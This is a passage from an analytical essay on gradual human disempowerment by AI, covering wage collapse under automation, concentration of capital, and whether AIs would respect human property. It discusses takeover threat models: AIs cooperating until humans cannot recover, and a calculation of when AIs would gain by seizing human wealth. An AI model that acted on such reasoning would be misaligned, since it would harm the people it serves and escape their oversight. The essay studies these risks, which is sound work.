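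The essay also calculates that if a forecast ignores ten considerations that could each reverse the result, and the usual view has a 60% chance of being right on each, the whole forecast holds in only 0.6% of cases. This assumes that the ten are independent, and the same reasoning would weaken arguments on Kulveit's own side just as much. If an argument has six independent premises, each 90% likely, the chance that all six are true is only 53%.

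### Two earlier accounts

Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment, described a slow loss of control in *What failure looks like* (2019). People can find out by trial and error what gets Bob to vote for Alice, because votes are easy to count. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob decide whether he should. Christiano expected machine learning to widen this gap across society. Police forces would reduce complaints instead of crime, and shareholders would "own" profitable companies while their advisers manipulated them into thinking they had some effect on the world. People would get richer for a while, and there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. In the second half of his story, AIs that seek influence behave well until humans could no longer recover from a widespread failure, then stop cooperating. In both halves, researchers have failed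 to make AIs try to do what people intend, and even the slow half includes extortion and theft. Kulveit and his co-authors, by contrast, think human influence could gradually disappear even if each AI follows its instructions.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover, from an "accumulative" one, in which smaller harms weaken society until a shock causes a collapse it cannot recover from. In her example, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fabricated content has made rational public debate almost impossible, and criminals use AI to attack power grids and design pathogens. A government that watched for disasters might get plenty of warning of this scenario, which ends in visible ruin. It might get no warning of gradual disempowerment as Kulveit describes it,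 because the economy could boom and crime could fall while it happened.

### Do institutions serve people because they need them?

Much of the argument depends on the second premise. Kulveit and colleagues write that states' reliance on people creates "the majority of alignment" between governments and the governed. They don't measure this, and they have no society without that reliance to compare against, because every society so far has relied on people.

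Being needed is not enough to protect people. Slaveholders needed the people they enslaved and treated them abominably. A state that needs obedient subjects may well use its schools to teach obedience, a possibility raised by the title of Agustina Paglayan's study of public schools, *Education or Indoctrination?*, which Kulveit and his co-authors cite. A commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* offered Belarus as a warning, because its rulers did not yield to large protests after Alexander Lukashenko claimed an election victory. Belarus still needed its workers at the time, so the example shows that being needed can give people little protection. People benefit from being needed when they can also refuse to cooperate, and can do so together.

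It may not be necessary either. Another commenter asked why modern economies support so many people who neither work nor pay much tax. If institutions looked after only the people they needed, they would probably abandon people with severe disabilities, but rich democracies mostly don't. Someone replied that workers care about relatives who can't work, but that societies have still sometimes treated "unproductive" people cruelly, even killing them.

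Today's non-workers are an imperfect comparison for humans under full automation, because they live among workers who love them or who expect to be old themselves. If no humans worked, nobody with economic leverage would have a human parent or child. AIs might still care about people, having learned from human writing, but that would protect people in a different way from how pensioners are protected now.

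It seems safest to accept a weaker version of the premise, in which being needed is one of several things that protect people, along with affection, habit and law. People who are needed can put pressure on the powerful if they can organise. Losing this protection would make bad treatment more likely, though nobody can yet say by how much. That is enough to justify worry about full automation, but not to show that institutions would turn against people by default.

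### Would the loss be permanent?

People have often got rid of terrible regimes. Kulveit and his co-authors point out that those regimes still relied on humans and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. A state whose soldiers, officials and taxpayers are mostly machines could neglect its population for much longer. It might also be able to predict a revolt and stop it early.

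Christiano gave a related reason on AXRP (2021). Once people have delegated their work to 100 billion AI "employees", he said, they have made a system much more powerful than themselves, and it could stop them from reversing that decision. Almost everyone who did anything in the world would oppose going back, and nearly all of them would be AIs. This argument assumes that the AIs have wishes of their own. If they only did as they were told, the opposition would have to come from the people and companies that profited from them, which is a more familiar political problem.

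People might also lose the ability to take back control even if nobody resisted them. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a cycle in which human judgement looks slow and expensive, so officials bypass it. People then get less practice and lose the expertise and standing to challenge an AI's decisions, which makes bypassing them even more sensible. The cycle is plausible, but it doesn't show that the loss would be permanent, because people can relearn a skill if they have the time and are allowed to use it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) more cautiously says that delegation may reduce human influence if people come to depend on AI systems and no longer have practical ways to contest or replace them. A city that runs its water supply with AI could still take back control if it keeps trained engineers and manual controls.

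In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group describe only feedback that makes things worse. He finds the people in their accounts oddly passive. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers have recently used strikes and collective bargaining to demand rules on AI. He expects the prospect of advanced AI to provoke organised conflict, possibly before the technology arrives. He also thinks many of the workers it displaces will be skilled professionals who are good at organising.

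His examples support a narrower conclusion than he draws. As he admits, the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. The writers could put pressure on the studios because the studios needed scripts, and automation would remove that leverage. Resistance is therefore most likely to succeed early, while a strike can still hurt employers. Kulveit and his co-authors also think people can still intervene now, for instance by taxing AI revenue or requiring human oversight of critical decisions. They add that the more wealth a society forgoes through such a rule, the more reason companies have to get around it.

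Jedlička also doubts that the change would be as uniform as the 2025 paper's phrase "global and permanent" implies. The European Union, China and the United States already regulate AI differently, and he expects their paths to diverge. Kulveit and his co-authors answer that countries that hold back would fall behind, leaving the most powerful economies in states where people have the least influence. But a country can fall behind and still govern itself, as many countries much poorer and weaker than the United States do today. A country that kept humans in charge could be in a similar position, provided that its far stronger neighbours were better off trading with it than taking it over.

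## What happens to human income and wealth when labour is no longer needed?

Most people live mainly on wages, so broad automation would first affect them by changing what an hour of work can buy. People will probably always have something worth selling, as optimists often argue, even if AIs do everything better. But the pay isn't guaranteed to cover food and rent.

### What an hour of work would be worth

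The reply relies on comparative advantage, a principle economists trace to David Ricardo. Two parties can both gain from trade, even if one is better at everything, if each concentrates on the work for which it gives up the least other work.

Suppose that in an hour an AI with a robot body can write 100 reports or pack 20 boxes, while Maria can write one report or pack 10 boxes. For each box packed, the AI gives up five reports it could have written, while Maria gives up only a tenth of a report. So Maria packs 10 boxes and trades them to the AI for 20 reports, which is 20 times what she could have written in that hour. The AI gains too, because it would have written 50 fewer reports if it had packed those boxes itself.

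An hour of Maria's work saves the AI half an hour, so nobody will pay her more for it than the price of half an hour of AI time. If AI time costs $40 an hour, she can earn up to $20. If companies then copy the software and build more robots until AI time costs $1 an hour, she can earn at most 50 cents, even though her comparative advantage hasn't changed.

Fifty cents an hour might still be enough to live on. If AI labour were the only cost of everything Maria buys, prices would also fall to a fortieth of their old level, and 50 cents would buy what $20 used to buy. Cheap copying makes her poorer only if she needs things that also require something scarce. Food requires land and energy, and AI companies want both. If a day's food still costs $10, Maria can't afford it on the $4 she earns in eight hours, even though she and her employer both still gain from the trade.

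Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, made the same objection to the argument from comparative advantage. He added that wages used to have a natural floor. If pay fell too low for workers to survive, there would be fewer workers, and wages would recover. If AIs can replace the missing workers, the floor becomes the cost of an AI's energy, which could be far below the cost of keeping a person alive.

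### What economists' models predict

Barnett's model is a standard production function with land added:

Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c, where a + b + c = 1

Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is labour, K is capital and W is land. In a competitive market, the wage equals the output that one more worker adds. AIs that can do any job count as extra labour.

With invented values of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for a, b and c, wages fall to about 6% of their old level if AIs increase the supply of labour a thousandfold and everything else stays the same. If capital also grows a thousandfold, wages fall only by half, because land is the only input that hasn't grown. Doubling A would then return wages to their original level.

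Barnett thinks technology could win this race for many years, because AIs would also do research and build factories. He doubts it could win forever, because productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per unit of input by about 10^129, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. In his article for Epoch AI, he put the chance that human wages fall below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. These are his own guesses rather than results from the model, and they allow for laws that protect human workers and for customers who prefer to hire people.

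Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is more hopeful about wages, mainly because he treats land differently. He assumes that AI can do every kind of work if it has enough computing power, and that computing power will grow without limit. He calls work "bottleneck" if it must expand for the economy to keep growing, as energy production must, and "supplementary" if it need not, as with crafts or hospitality. In the long run AIs do every kind of bottleneck work, perhaps alongside people, but may leave some supplementary work entirely to humans. In both kinds, a worker earns at most the cost of the computing power that could replace her, as Maria does.

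In this model, output grows with computing power but wages don't, so labour's share of income falls towards zero. If H is all human work, measured by the computing power needed to replicate it, and Q is all the computing power in machines, the labour share is at most H / (Q + H). Restrepo illustrates this with estimates that a human brain performs 10^15 to 10^18 operations a second, and all the world's computers together perform about 10^21.

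On those figures, eight billion human brains still have at least 8,000 times the capacity of all computers combined. Computing power would have to double 13 times to match them using the low estimate, and 23 times using the high one. Replacing an accountant may take far less computing power than a brain has, so the change could come sooner. But the labour share reaches zero only in the limit, and Restrepo's result doesn't imply a date for it.

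He also shows that total wages would be no lower than before AI. If a few workers moved to a zone without AI and worked exactly as they used to, they would produce as much as before. If their work were worth less than that in the AI economy, moving them to the zone would increase total output, and in an efficient market they would already have moved.

The argument works if human skill and computing power are the only scarce resources. If land is scarce too, the people in the zone have to compete for it with AI businesses. Restrepo thinks this danger is limited, because AI would help expand the supply of land and energy. He adds that wages and land rents together would still rise, though this would benefit landowners more than tenants. His guarantee also covers workers only as a group, so nurses might gain while accountants lose.

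The path to full automation also affects wages. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) ranks tasks by how hard they are to automate and finds that wages depend on how many very hard ones there are. With enough of them, wages and output can rise forever at roughly the pace of the past century, but with too few, wages eventually collapse. In the paper's "aggressive" scenario, AI becomes able to do every task within five years, and wages collapse as that point approaches.

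*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) summarises two opposing effects on wages. Automation lowers wages by taking work away from people, while new capital raises them by making the remaining human tasks more valuable. Fast enough automation can therefore lower wages even if some tasks always stay with humans. Korinek and Suh find that slowing automation could bring workers large gains, but society would give up a growing fraction of its output.

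Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, assume that AI can take over only "intelligence" work, which people can do remotely. Humans still have a role in physical work, which in their terms includes surgery and classroom teaching. Kording and Marinescu also assume that each kind of work makes the other more valuable, just as a better recipe is more useful when there is someone to cook it.

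In their baseline simulation, wages first rise because cheaper intelligence makes the whole economy more productive. Wages later fall as people who have lost office jobs crowd into physical ones. Business Insider's *The AI pay boost could peak sooner than you think, professor says* reports Marinescu's warning that wage growth may slow once AI does about a third of cognitive tasks.

This reversal depends on the assumptions. If the stock of AI doubles every six months, wages in the simulation rise throughout automation and then level off. If it doubles every two years and virtual products can easily replace physical ones, wages rise, fall, and then rise again once AI does all the intelligence work. Each of these recoveries relies on physical work that still needs people. If robots could do that work too, the conclusions of Barnett and Restrepo would apply again.

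In a talk called *The economics of transformative AI*, Korinek argued that no economic law requires technology to create jobs. It did so in the past because production needed human labour, which was scarce. Two centuries of rising wages are therefore good evidence about the effects of machines that need workers, but much weaker evidence about the effects of full automation.

### What the labour market can tell us so far

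The labour share of about 60% mentioned earlier leaves roughly 40% for the owners of capital and land. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, put the capital share in rich countries at 20% to 40% for most of their history. They note that it has recently risen to as much as 44% in the US nonfarm business sector, but the share for the whole US economy is lower and has changed less.

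A rise of this size could have several causes, such as companies replacing workers with machines or making higher profits because they faced less competition. A lower labour share also doesn't necessarily mean lower pay. If the economy doubles while labour's share falls from 60% to 50%, total wages still rise by two thirds.

A steady labour share wouldn't mean that wages are safe either. Trammell and Patel think that as long as some important work still needs people, better AI could make that work more valuable and even raise labour's share. Wages would then look healthy until shortly before AI learned to do the remaining work.

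Young workers' jobs may respond sooner, because a company can stop hiring juniors without dismissing anyone. But in Restrepo's model, employment in a task can drop suddenly when AI takes it over, and workers then move to other tasks and may end up better paid. A fall in junior hiring could therefore be either this kind of upheaval or the start of a permanent decline. To tell which, we would need to know what work the young people found instead and what it paid.

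Kording and Marinescu propose a more specific test, which is whether the share of people employed in intelligence work is falling. In their model, automation can lower wages only if that share falls. A fall would not prove that wages would drop, because higher output might offset it. They also cite research finding that language models had raised productivity across the economy only slightly by 2025, so data from that period mostly reflect an economy that AI had barely changed.

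### Could AIs get rich?

The Mechanize founders accept that wages will probably collapse. In *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), they argue that most people would be much better off anyway, because people also earn money from investments. If they are right about wages, human prosperity depends on how much capital humans own and which humans own it.

A commenter on Barnett's moral argument for AI autonomy asked how independent AIs would get any capital, since humans start with all of it. A few people might give AIs money, but probably not a large fraction of the world's wealth. A government that paid every AI a basic income would go bankrupt if someone created enough of them. AIs could work, but competition among them would push their pay down to what it costs to run them, so they would have nothing left to save.

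Barnett replied that freed slaves also started with little and earned their living through paid work. He saw nothing wrong with AIs earning subsistence wages, but thought they might earn more at first. Capital is plentiful today and labour is scarce, which keeps wages well above subsistence, and early AIs would enter the same labour market. He suggested that if GPT-4o could own itself and sell its labour, it might earn $20 a month, enough to pay for its hosting and perhaps for other goals. He also thought that regulation might make new AIs expensive to create and so keep their wages high.

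The example overstates what a self-owning GPT-4o could earn. OpenAI could charge $20 a month for ChatGPT partly because nobody else was allowed to sell copies of its models. A self-owning GPT-4o would have to compete with other copies of itself, each of which could accept slightly less. The same process lowers human wages in Barnett's Epoch article. If there are enough AIs to push Maria's pay below subsistence, there are also enough to push their own pay close to their running costs.

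Barnett can still reply that AIs might earn a surplus in the early years, while they are scarce, and invest it. The commenter is right that AIs would probably start with a small share of wealth, but that share can become large if their wealth grows faster than everyone else's.

*Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, an essay by the blogger Beren, gives several reasons why owning capital might not protect people. Economic revolutions create new kinds of capital. Landowners held most of Europe's wealth before the Industrial Revolution, but factories and railways then earned the highest returns. People can't buy a share of everything through an index fund, because it mostly holds established companies and misses the new ones that grow fastest. Investors also rarely know exactly what a venture is worth, so they may charge too little to fund it. If an AI business can make $1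 million from a machine and a human lender charges it $100,000, the AI keeps the other $900,000.

Commenters disputed the comparison with the aristocracy. One pointed out that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Another answered that we notice the families who kept their fortunes and forget those who lost them. The objector under Barnett's essay had noted that people overtook the aristocrats by earning wages, which AIs might be unable to do.

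Another reply to Beren is that humans with well-aligned AIs would have no information disadvantage. Aristocrats who owned 90% of the capital might have kept it if 90% of the industrialists had been working loyally for them. So the difference in how fast human and AI wealth grow depends partly on whether AIs that serve people invest as well as AIs that serve themselves.

### A century of unequal growth

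The following illustration uses invented numbers. Humans start with 99% of all wealth and AIs with 1%. Human wealth grows at a continuous rate of 15% a year and AI wealth at 25%. After t years, the human share is 99 / (99 + e^(0.1t)), where 0.1 is the gap between the two growth rates.

| Years | Human wealth compared with the start | Human share of all wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99% |
| 25 | 43 times | 89% |
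| 50 | 1,800 times | 40% |
| 75 | 77,000 times | 5% |
| 100 | 3.3 million times | 0.45% |

Nobody loses money at any point in this century. In the first 25 years, humans become 43 times richer and still own nearly everything, so they would probably be delighted. AIs overtake them after about 46 years.

The result depends heavily on the gap in growth rates. If AI-held wealth grew only one percentage point a year faster than human-held wealth, AIs would take about 460 years to own half of all wealth. If both grew at the same rate, humans would keep their 99% forever. The illustration shows the effect of a persistent gap, but it is not evidence that the gap would be 10 points.

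Being 3.3 million times richer doesn't help with things whose supply is fixed. Suppose humans and AIs always spend the same constant fraction of their wealth on renting land. Rents then rise in line with total wealth, and the share of land humans can afford equals their share of total wealth, which is 99% at the start, 40% after 50 years and 0.45% after 100.

The world has roughly 6,000 square metres of farmland per person today. If the population stayed the same, 0.45% of that would be about 27 square metres each. People might therefore struggle to rent a vegetable garden, even if they could buy millions of times more manufactured goods. Their relative disempowerment would have become absolute unless they had found a way to grow food on very little land.

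Humans would be much safer if they owned the land. Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources earn about 5% of world income. If humans owned all of these resources and never sold them, they would keep receiving at least 5% of world income for as long as that share lasted, however rich the AIs became. They could also refuse to rent out their farms. The outcome in the final row of the table could therefore happen only if humans had sold most of their land or AIs had acquired it in some other way.

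### If humans own everything

Suppose instead that the law never allows AIs to own anything. Humans then own all of a vastly larger economy, and the question is how that ownership is divided among them.

Today, the need for labour limits how far inequality can grow. In Trammell and Patel's example, if the rich keep buying hammers, there aren't enough hands to use them, so each extra hammer is worth less and each pair of hands is worth more. Saving by the rich thus lowers the return on capital and raises wages. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 77 studies which consistently found that capital is not a good substitute for labour, at least in the US.

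They think the economist Thomas Piketty was therefore wrong to claim that wealth has always tended to concentrate through saving. But if robots can use the hammers, extra capital no longer requires extra workers. Piketty would then be right about the future, because more saving by the rich would no longer raise anybody's wages.

If nearly all income comes from capital, people receive income roughly in proportion to the capital they own. In 2023 the wealthiest 1% of Americans owned 54% of the publicly traded stock held by US households, the next 9% owned 39%, and the bottom half owned 1%. If all income were divided this way, the average person in the bottom half would receive a fiftieth of the national average.

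If the economy grew 1,800-fold, someone with a fiftieth of the average income would still earn 36 times today's average. This is the optimists' strongest point, and it applies to anyone who owns even a little. But 42% of Americans owned no stock at all in 2022, so they had no shares that could grow with the economy. The poorest half hold about half their wealth in property, mostly their own homes. Trammell and Patel consider a cheap house an almost uniquely bad asset for profiting from automation, because it is of no use to robot factories.

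They also expect the gap to widen, because rich people tend to save more of their income and large investors can buy into private companies that small investors can't. Private companies' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. If the richest 1% start with 54% of the capital and theirs grows two percentage points a year faster than everyone else's, they will own about 90% after a century.

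In Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht complains that Trammell and Patel's essay mixes together many issues, including how easily machines replace workers and how much investors' returns differ. It helps to separate these two, because full automation would make income as unequal as ownership but would not by itself make ownership more unequal. Trammell and Patel say that if everyone saved at the same rate, earned the same return, paid the same tax and suffered no shocks, inequality would settle at a very high level.

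Rudolf Laine, in *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, is less worried about poverty than about a society in which nobody can rise. He calculates that if the wealth of American billionaires doubled 16 times, 1% of it would be enough to give everyone on Earth the equivalent of $500,000. But people without money would lose the chance to outcompete people who have it.

Laine argues that it is currently hard to buy talent with money. Jeff Bezos's rocket company, Blue Origin, started two years before SpaceX and had far more funding for most of its history, but SpaceX overtook it. Gifted people are rare, investors find them hard to recognise, and many of them care about things other than pay. But anyone with enough computing power can run a copy of the best AI, and it will work on whatever the owner wants. An investor could then launch hundreds of AI-run startups without finding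 any human founders.

Poor countries could stay poor in the same way. They have often grown quickly by combining imported machines with their own underused workers. Trammell and Patel expect this catching up to slow or stop once machines don't need workers. Oil or minerals would help some of these countries, but natural resources earn only 5% of world income, and foreigners own many of the resources in poor countries.

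### Would it help to give everyone capital?

A basic income gives people money but leaves the machines with their present owners. In the invented country of the previous section, citizens came to depend on the government for 93% of their income. Universal capital ownership would instead give each citizen a stake in the companies. After-tax profits in that country were 205.8, so if companies paid out all of it and citizens together owned 29% of the companies, they would receive the same 60 in dividends.

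Trammell and Patel prefer redistributing capital to redistributing income because they think it is the only way to keep the means of production, and the power that comes with them, widely spread. They would tax large fortunes and inheritances and perhaps give every newborn some capital. Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing out the income from it.

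Even if everyone started with equal wealth, it wouldn't stay equal for long. Suppose two sisters receive identical shares that return 15% a year, and one reinvests everything while the other spends a fifth of her returns. After 50 years the first is about 4.5 times as rich as the second. Someone who squanders her fortune today can go back to work, but after full automation she and her children might never recover. Trammell and Patel therefore consider limiting how quickly people may spend their capital. A simpler rule would be to give everyone shares they can't sell, though this would also stop people from using the money when they need it most.

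Small investors could pool their shares to get the returns that large investors get. A single national fund could hold everyone's capital and buy into private companies. But whoever managed it would control a huge part of the economy, so power would be concentrated even though income was widely spread. Many smaller funds would avoid this but earn lower returns.

Redistribution would also slow growth more than it does today, because an automated economy grows mainly by reinvesting its profits, and owners could avoid redistribution by building new factories abroad. The slowdown may be worth accepting in an economy growing as fast as the one in the table, because half of a 1,800-fold increase is still a 900-fold increase. A share of that wealth would also help a person who owns nothing far more than losing it would hurt a billionaire.

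The case is weaker if AIs can own wealth and their wealth keeps growing faster than humans' does. After 100 years in the table above, humans would hold only 0.45% of all wealth, and universal ownership would divide that share equally among them. No one would be poor relative to other people, but AIs would still outbid them for land. To prevent this, the human funds would need to hold land and own enough of the fastest-growing AI businesses to close the gap in returns.

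National funds would also leave most of the world out. Laine doubts that countries would extend generous payments to foreigners. A fund that owned American AI companies on behalf of Americans would pay nothing to a garment worker in Bangladesh whose factory had closed.

Even a fair global scheme for sharing ownership would give people less leverage than jobs do, because when a shareholder sells her shares, the machines keep running under a new owner.

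## Would property rights protect humans who no longer work?

People who live entirely on what they own can't threaten to strike, as workers can. They need AIs to keep respecting their property rights, even though AIs may one day be strong enough to ignore them. Patel, in *Give AIs a stake in the future*, writes that humanity's whole stake would then depend on today's laws, contracts and property rights surviving. He thinks they are most likely to survive if AIs do better by working within them.

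Some critics think forecasters take the survival of property rights for granted. *Dos Capital* lists permanent respect for private property among the unstated assumptions behind predictions that careful investors will end up owning galaxies. *On Owning Galaxies* attributes such predictions to "a huge lack of imagination for the future". Assadi, however, argues that AIs would respect human property even after they no longer needed humans for anything.

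### Why AIs might spare people they don't need

In Salib and Goldstein's game, AIs keep the peace because they gain from trading with humans. When a reader asked whether AIs with property rights would end up owning everything, they answered that a key question is whether humans keep an absolute or comparative advantage in producing something. Assadi does not assume that humans keep such an advantage and relies instead on each AI's concern for its own property.

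He illustrates this with Alaska, whose total wealth he puts at roughly $1 trillion, excluding federal property. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a war if Alaska resisted. Assadi accepts that Americans care about Alaskans, but he thinks the main reason they don't rob Alaskans is that everyone else would wonder who was next. He told Filan that someone who expects to lose her restaurant tomorrow has little reason to clean its floors today. If people stopped putting in that kind of effort, the robbers would have less to buy with their new wealth.

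Assadi then imagined a future in which three tiers of AI all do some of the work. The A AIs are the weakest, the C AIs are the best, and humans rank below all three tiers. If the B and C AIs took everything humans owned because humans were weak, the A AIs would notice that they were now the weakest. The B AIs could infer that they would be the weakest after an attack on the A tier, and the C AIs could infer that a D tier, which nobody had built yet, might one day threaten them.

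Assadi sums this up by adapting the pastor Martin Niemöller's lines about the Nazis: "first they came for the humans, and I did not speak out". The comparison supports Assadi's argument less than it seems to, because Niemöller learned the lesson late. By his own account, he first supported Hitler and became a dissident only when the regime began to target members of his own congregation. Many Germans never learned the lesson at all, and AIs would have to learn it before anyone targeted them.

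The argument doesn't depend on AIs sharing human feelings about ownership. Assadi notes that hunter-gatherers forced skilled hunters to share their kills and sometimes murdered those who refused, so respect for private property is hardly a human instinct. He thinks large societies adopted private property because it is useful. He calls it a focal point, a rule that each person follows because she expects everyone else to. An existing rule also has an advantage because nobody has to negotiate it.

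Assadi also differs from Salib and Goldstein over alignment, which they treat as fixed. If AIs could demand wages, a company could recover its training costs only by building AIs that wanted to pay it back, so Assadi expects property rights to give companies a commercial reason to solve alignment. Filan objected that a company able to make its AIs hand over their wages could probably make them do anything else, and then nobody would need the property rights for safety. Assadi replied that the values of later AIs may drift from those of the first ones. In his view, people would rely on alignment for safety at first and gradually come to rely on property rights instead.

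### Could AIs draw a line between the useful and the useless?

Filan doubted that the A AIs would see themselves in the humans' position. Assadi's case for property is that it helps productive agents coordinate and rewards their effort. If humans produce nothing in 2100, robbing them wouldn't discourage anyone from working. The A AIs still do useful work, which clearly distinguishes them from the humans, so the stronger AIs can take from those who produce nothing and spare everyone else.

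Assadi answered that the A AIs will one day be useless too, and will still own whatever they have saved. If they help establish a rule that non-workers may be robbed, they could later be robbed under it, so the rule is bad for anyone who expects to stop working one day. He added that AIs might want to retire and enjoy their wealth, but he had no evidence for this and didn't rely on it.

This is a substantive answer, but it depends on AIs expecting to become obsolete. Filan suggested that developers could design AIs to be easy to upgrade, in which case an old model might never fall behind. Assadi asked why people couldn't be upgraded as well, and Filan thought that would be harder because nobody designed the human brain to be upgraded. Filan also wondered whether AI progress must eventually reach a physical limit. Assadi replied that fashions would still change, so the AI that is best at making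 one year's popular bracelet may not be the best at making the next year's.

Even AIs that feared becoming obsolete could support a rule that protected their own savings but not most humans' property. For example, the rule might protect only property earned by working in the automated economy. That would cover every AI that planned to retire but exclude most humans, who would have inherited their property or bought it before the economy was automated.

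Assadi does discuss a rule that would give property rights only to AIs. Like Barnett, he doubts that the world would divide into humans and AIs, and he adds that years of working together would blur the boundary. He also thinks that keeping AIs as slaves is the surest way to sharpen it. These are good reasons to expect that AIs wouldn't suddenly agree on such a rule, but they are less convincing if AIs had a century to discuss it.

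#### The threat of a strike

The best AIs might never expect to become obsolete. Filan imagined a case where these AIs make up 60% of the workforce, weaker AIs make up the other 40%, and humans contribute nothing. Assadi thought the weaker AIs would still protect the humans. If they saw the strong AIs rob humans, they might stop working, or demand higher wages to make up for the risk of being robbed themselves, and the robbery could cost the strong AIs more than it earned them.

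Filan pointed out that the strong AIs could get rid of the weaker ones too and run copies of themselves on the computers left behind. This makes conquest more tempting than it was for human armies, which could not copy themselves onto the land they took. Assadi replied that the weaker AIs could destroy their own data centre before they lost it, since computers are much easier to ruin than land. Assadi also said that an economy may always need small, cheap models for simple, repetitive jobs, so whoever destroyed the present ones would only have to build more. Filan thought valuable computers might also become much better protected. Neither claimed to know how this would turn out.

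A strike would require many AIs to act together in defence of property. If AIs can do that, perhaps they can also act together to change the rules. Assadi can reply that existing property rights are a focal point, because it is easier to defend a rule everyone already knows than to agree on a new one. That gives humans some initial protection, but how long it lasts depends on how good AIs become at making agreements.

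#### Much better cooperators

Assadi expects AIs to be better at this than people are, but not to avoid every difficulty. Even perfectly rational parties could face the bargaining problems described earlier. Two AIs could jointly build a third, which Assadi calls a treaty bot, to enforce a deal, but one of them could hide a back door in it.

Some AIs might cooperate in ways that humans couldn't join, excluding us much as we exclude ants. Assadi borrows a reply from the researcher Katja Grace, that ants could clean the insides of our pipes but we don't hire them because we can't explain the job to them, whereas AIs can talk to us. He also compares Amazon with a man selling ice cream on a beach. The man couldn't understand Amazon's legal structure or software even after years of study, but Amazon doesn't take his cart, because both businesses developed under the same property law.

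Filan objected that people kill pigs, even though a pig seems to understand well enough that it doesn't want to die, and even though Assadi's reasoning implies that people should worry about the example they are setting for AIs. Assadi replied that animals don't respect such a rule themselves, and that most people have never thought about how AIs might one day treat them, whereas AIs will know that stronger AIs are coming. He added that he might become a vegetarian again. But Filan pointed out that most people who work on AI risk eat meat, though they have thought a great deal about stronger successors. This is only a small piece of evidence, and it comes from humans rather than AIs, but it bears directly on the inference that Assadi expects AIs to make.

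Assadi accepts that his argument fails if a single AI, or a tightly organised group of AIs, gets far ahead of everyone else, because it would have no need to fear successors or reassure partners. Whether this happens depends partly on what economists call r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If r is above 1, AIs that improve their own software speed up without limit. If it is below 1, their progress slows down. Assadi thinks there may be about an even chance that r has been above 1 in recent AI research. But like Erdil, he expects shortages of chips and data to hold back a sudden explosion in AI progress, which he gives a 5% to 10% chance.

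### How much would AIs gain?

Erdil told Patel that AIs with almost all the income would gain little by taking the rest. He gave no numbers, but if humans hold a share h of all wealth, AIs that seize it increase their own wealth by h / (1 − h). That increase is about 1% when humans hold 1% of all wealth and about 67% when they hold 40%.

The gain also determines how much risk is worth taking. Suppose the AIs, acting together, can either keep their present share, 1 − h, for certain or try to take everything. If they try, they end up with nothing with probability q, perhaps because humans defeat them or because stronger AIs later follow their example. Otherwise they own the whole economy. On average they come out ahead only if 1 − q is greater than 1 − h, which means the risk q must be smaller than the human share h.

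| Human share of wealth | What seizure adds to AIs' wealth | Seizure pays only if the risk of ruin is below |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 67% | 40% |
| 20% | 25% | 20% |
| 5% | 5.3% | 5% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 1% |

Early in the transition, AIs are therefore tempted to seize human wealth even at fairly poor odds, though they may be too weak to succeed. The danger is that their chance of failure could fall faster than the human share of wealth. If humans still hold 20% of all wealth when AIs face only a 10% risk of ruin, seizure is worth the risk, even if the gain would have been tiny a few decades later.

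At the bottom of the table, a risk of just over 1% is enough to deter the AIs, and a smaller one would deter cautious AIs. But very powerful AIs might face no real danger from humans. The only remaining risk would then be the one Assadi describes, that AIs who rob others could later be robbed themselves. Erdil's argument reduces how much the AIs must fear this to be deterred, but it doesn't make Assadi's argument unnecessary.

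The calculation treats AIs as a single owner, but Erdil himself doubts that they are one. Suppose 1,000 AI firms of equal size share the 99% that humans don't own. Each holds about 0.1% of all wealth, so a firm that took the humans' 1% would become eleven times as rich. The other 999 would have good reason to stop it, since a firm eleven times their size would threaten them too. Humans would then be relying on a balance of power among AIs, as small countries have often relied on rivalry between large ones. Such rivalry has sometimes kept small countries safe and sometimes led their neighbours to divide them up.

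### What happened to weaker peoples and classes

Both sides appeal to history, but neither has gone into it very deeply. Assadi told Filan that he was no expert on the Cherokee case, and Erdil did not explain Patel's examples. The cases are still worth examining because several support a different conclusion from the one they are cited for.

#### War Communism

Under War Communism, from 1918 to 1921, the Bolsheviks seized industry without compensation, requisitioned grain from peasants and banned private trade. According to figures Assadi gave Filan, industrial output fell by 80%, urban wages by about two thirds and the grain harvest by 40%, and Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60% of their people. Assadi takes this to show what happens when a society abolishes property.

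It is hard to know how much of the collapse the policy caused. Russia had just lost a world war and was fighting a civil war, which would have ruined the economy under any property law. But Lenin's government thought the policy had failed, and in 1921 it let peasants sell their grain again.

The recovery that followed is a problem for Assadi. The Bolsheviks restored some security to peasants and traders, who produced things, but gave nothing back to the landlords, who had lived on rent. This was the division Filan described between the useful and the useless, and output still returned to roughly its pre-war level by the late 1920s. Stalin's later seizure of the peasants' farms gives Assadi some support, because people who had been spared did lose their property, but any fear they had of this did not protect the landlords.

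#### The Cherokee

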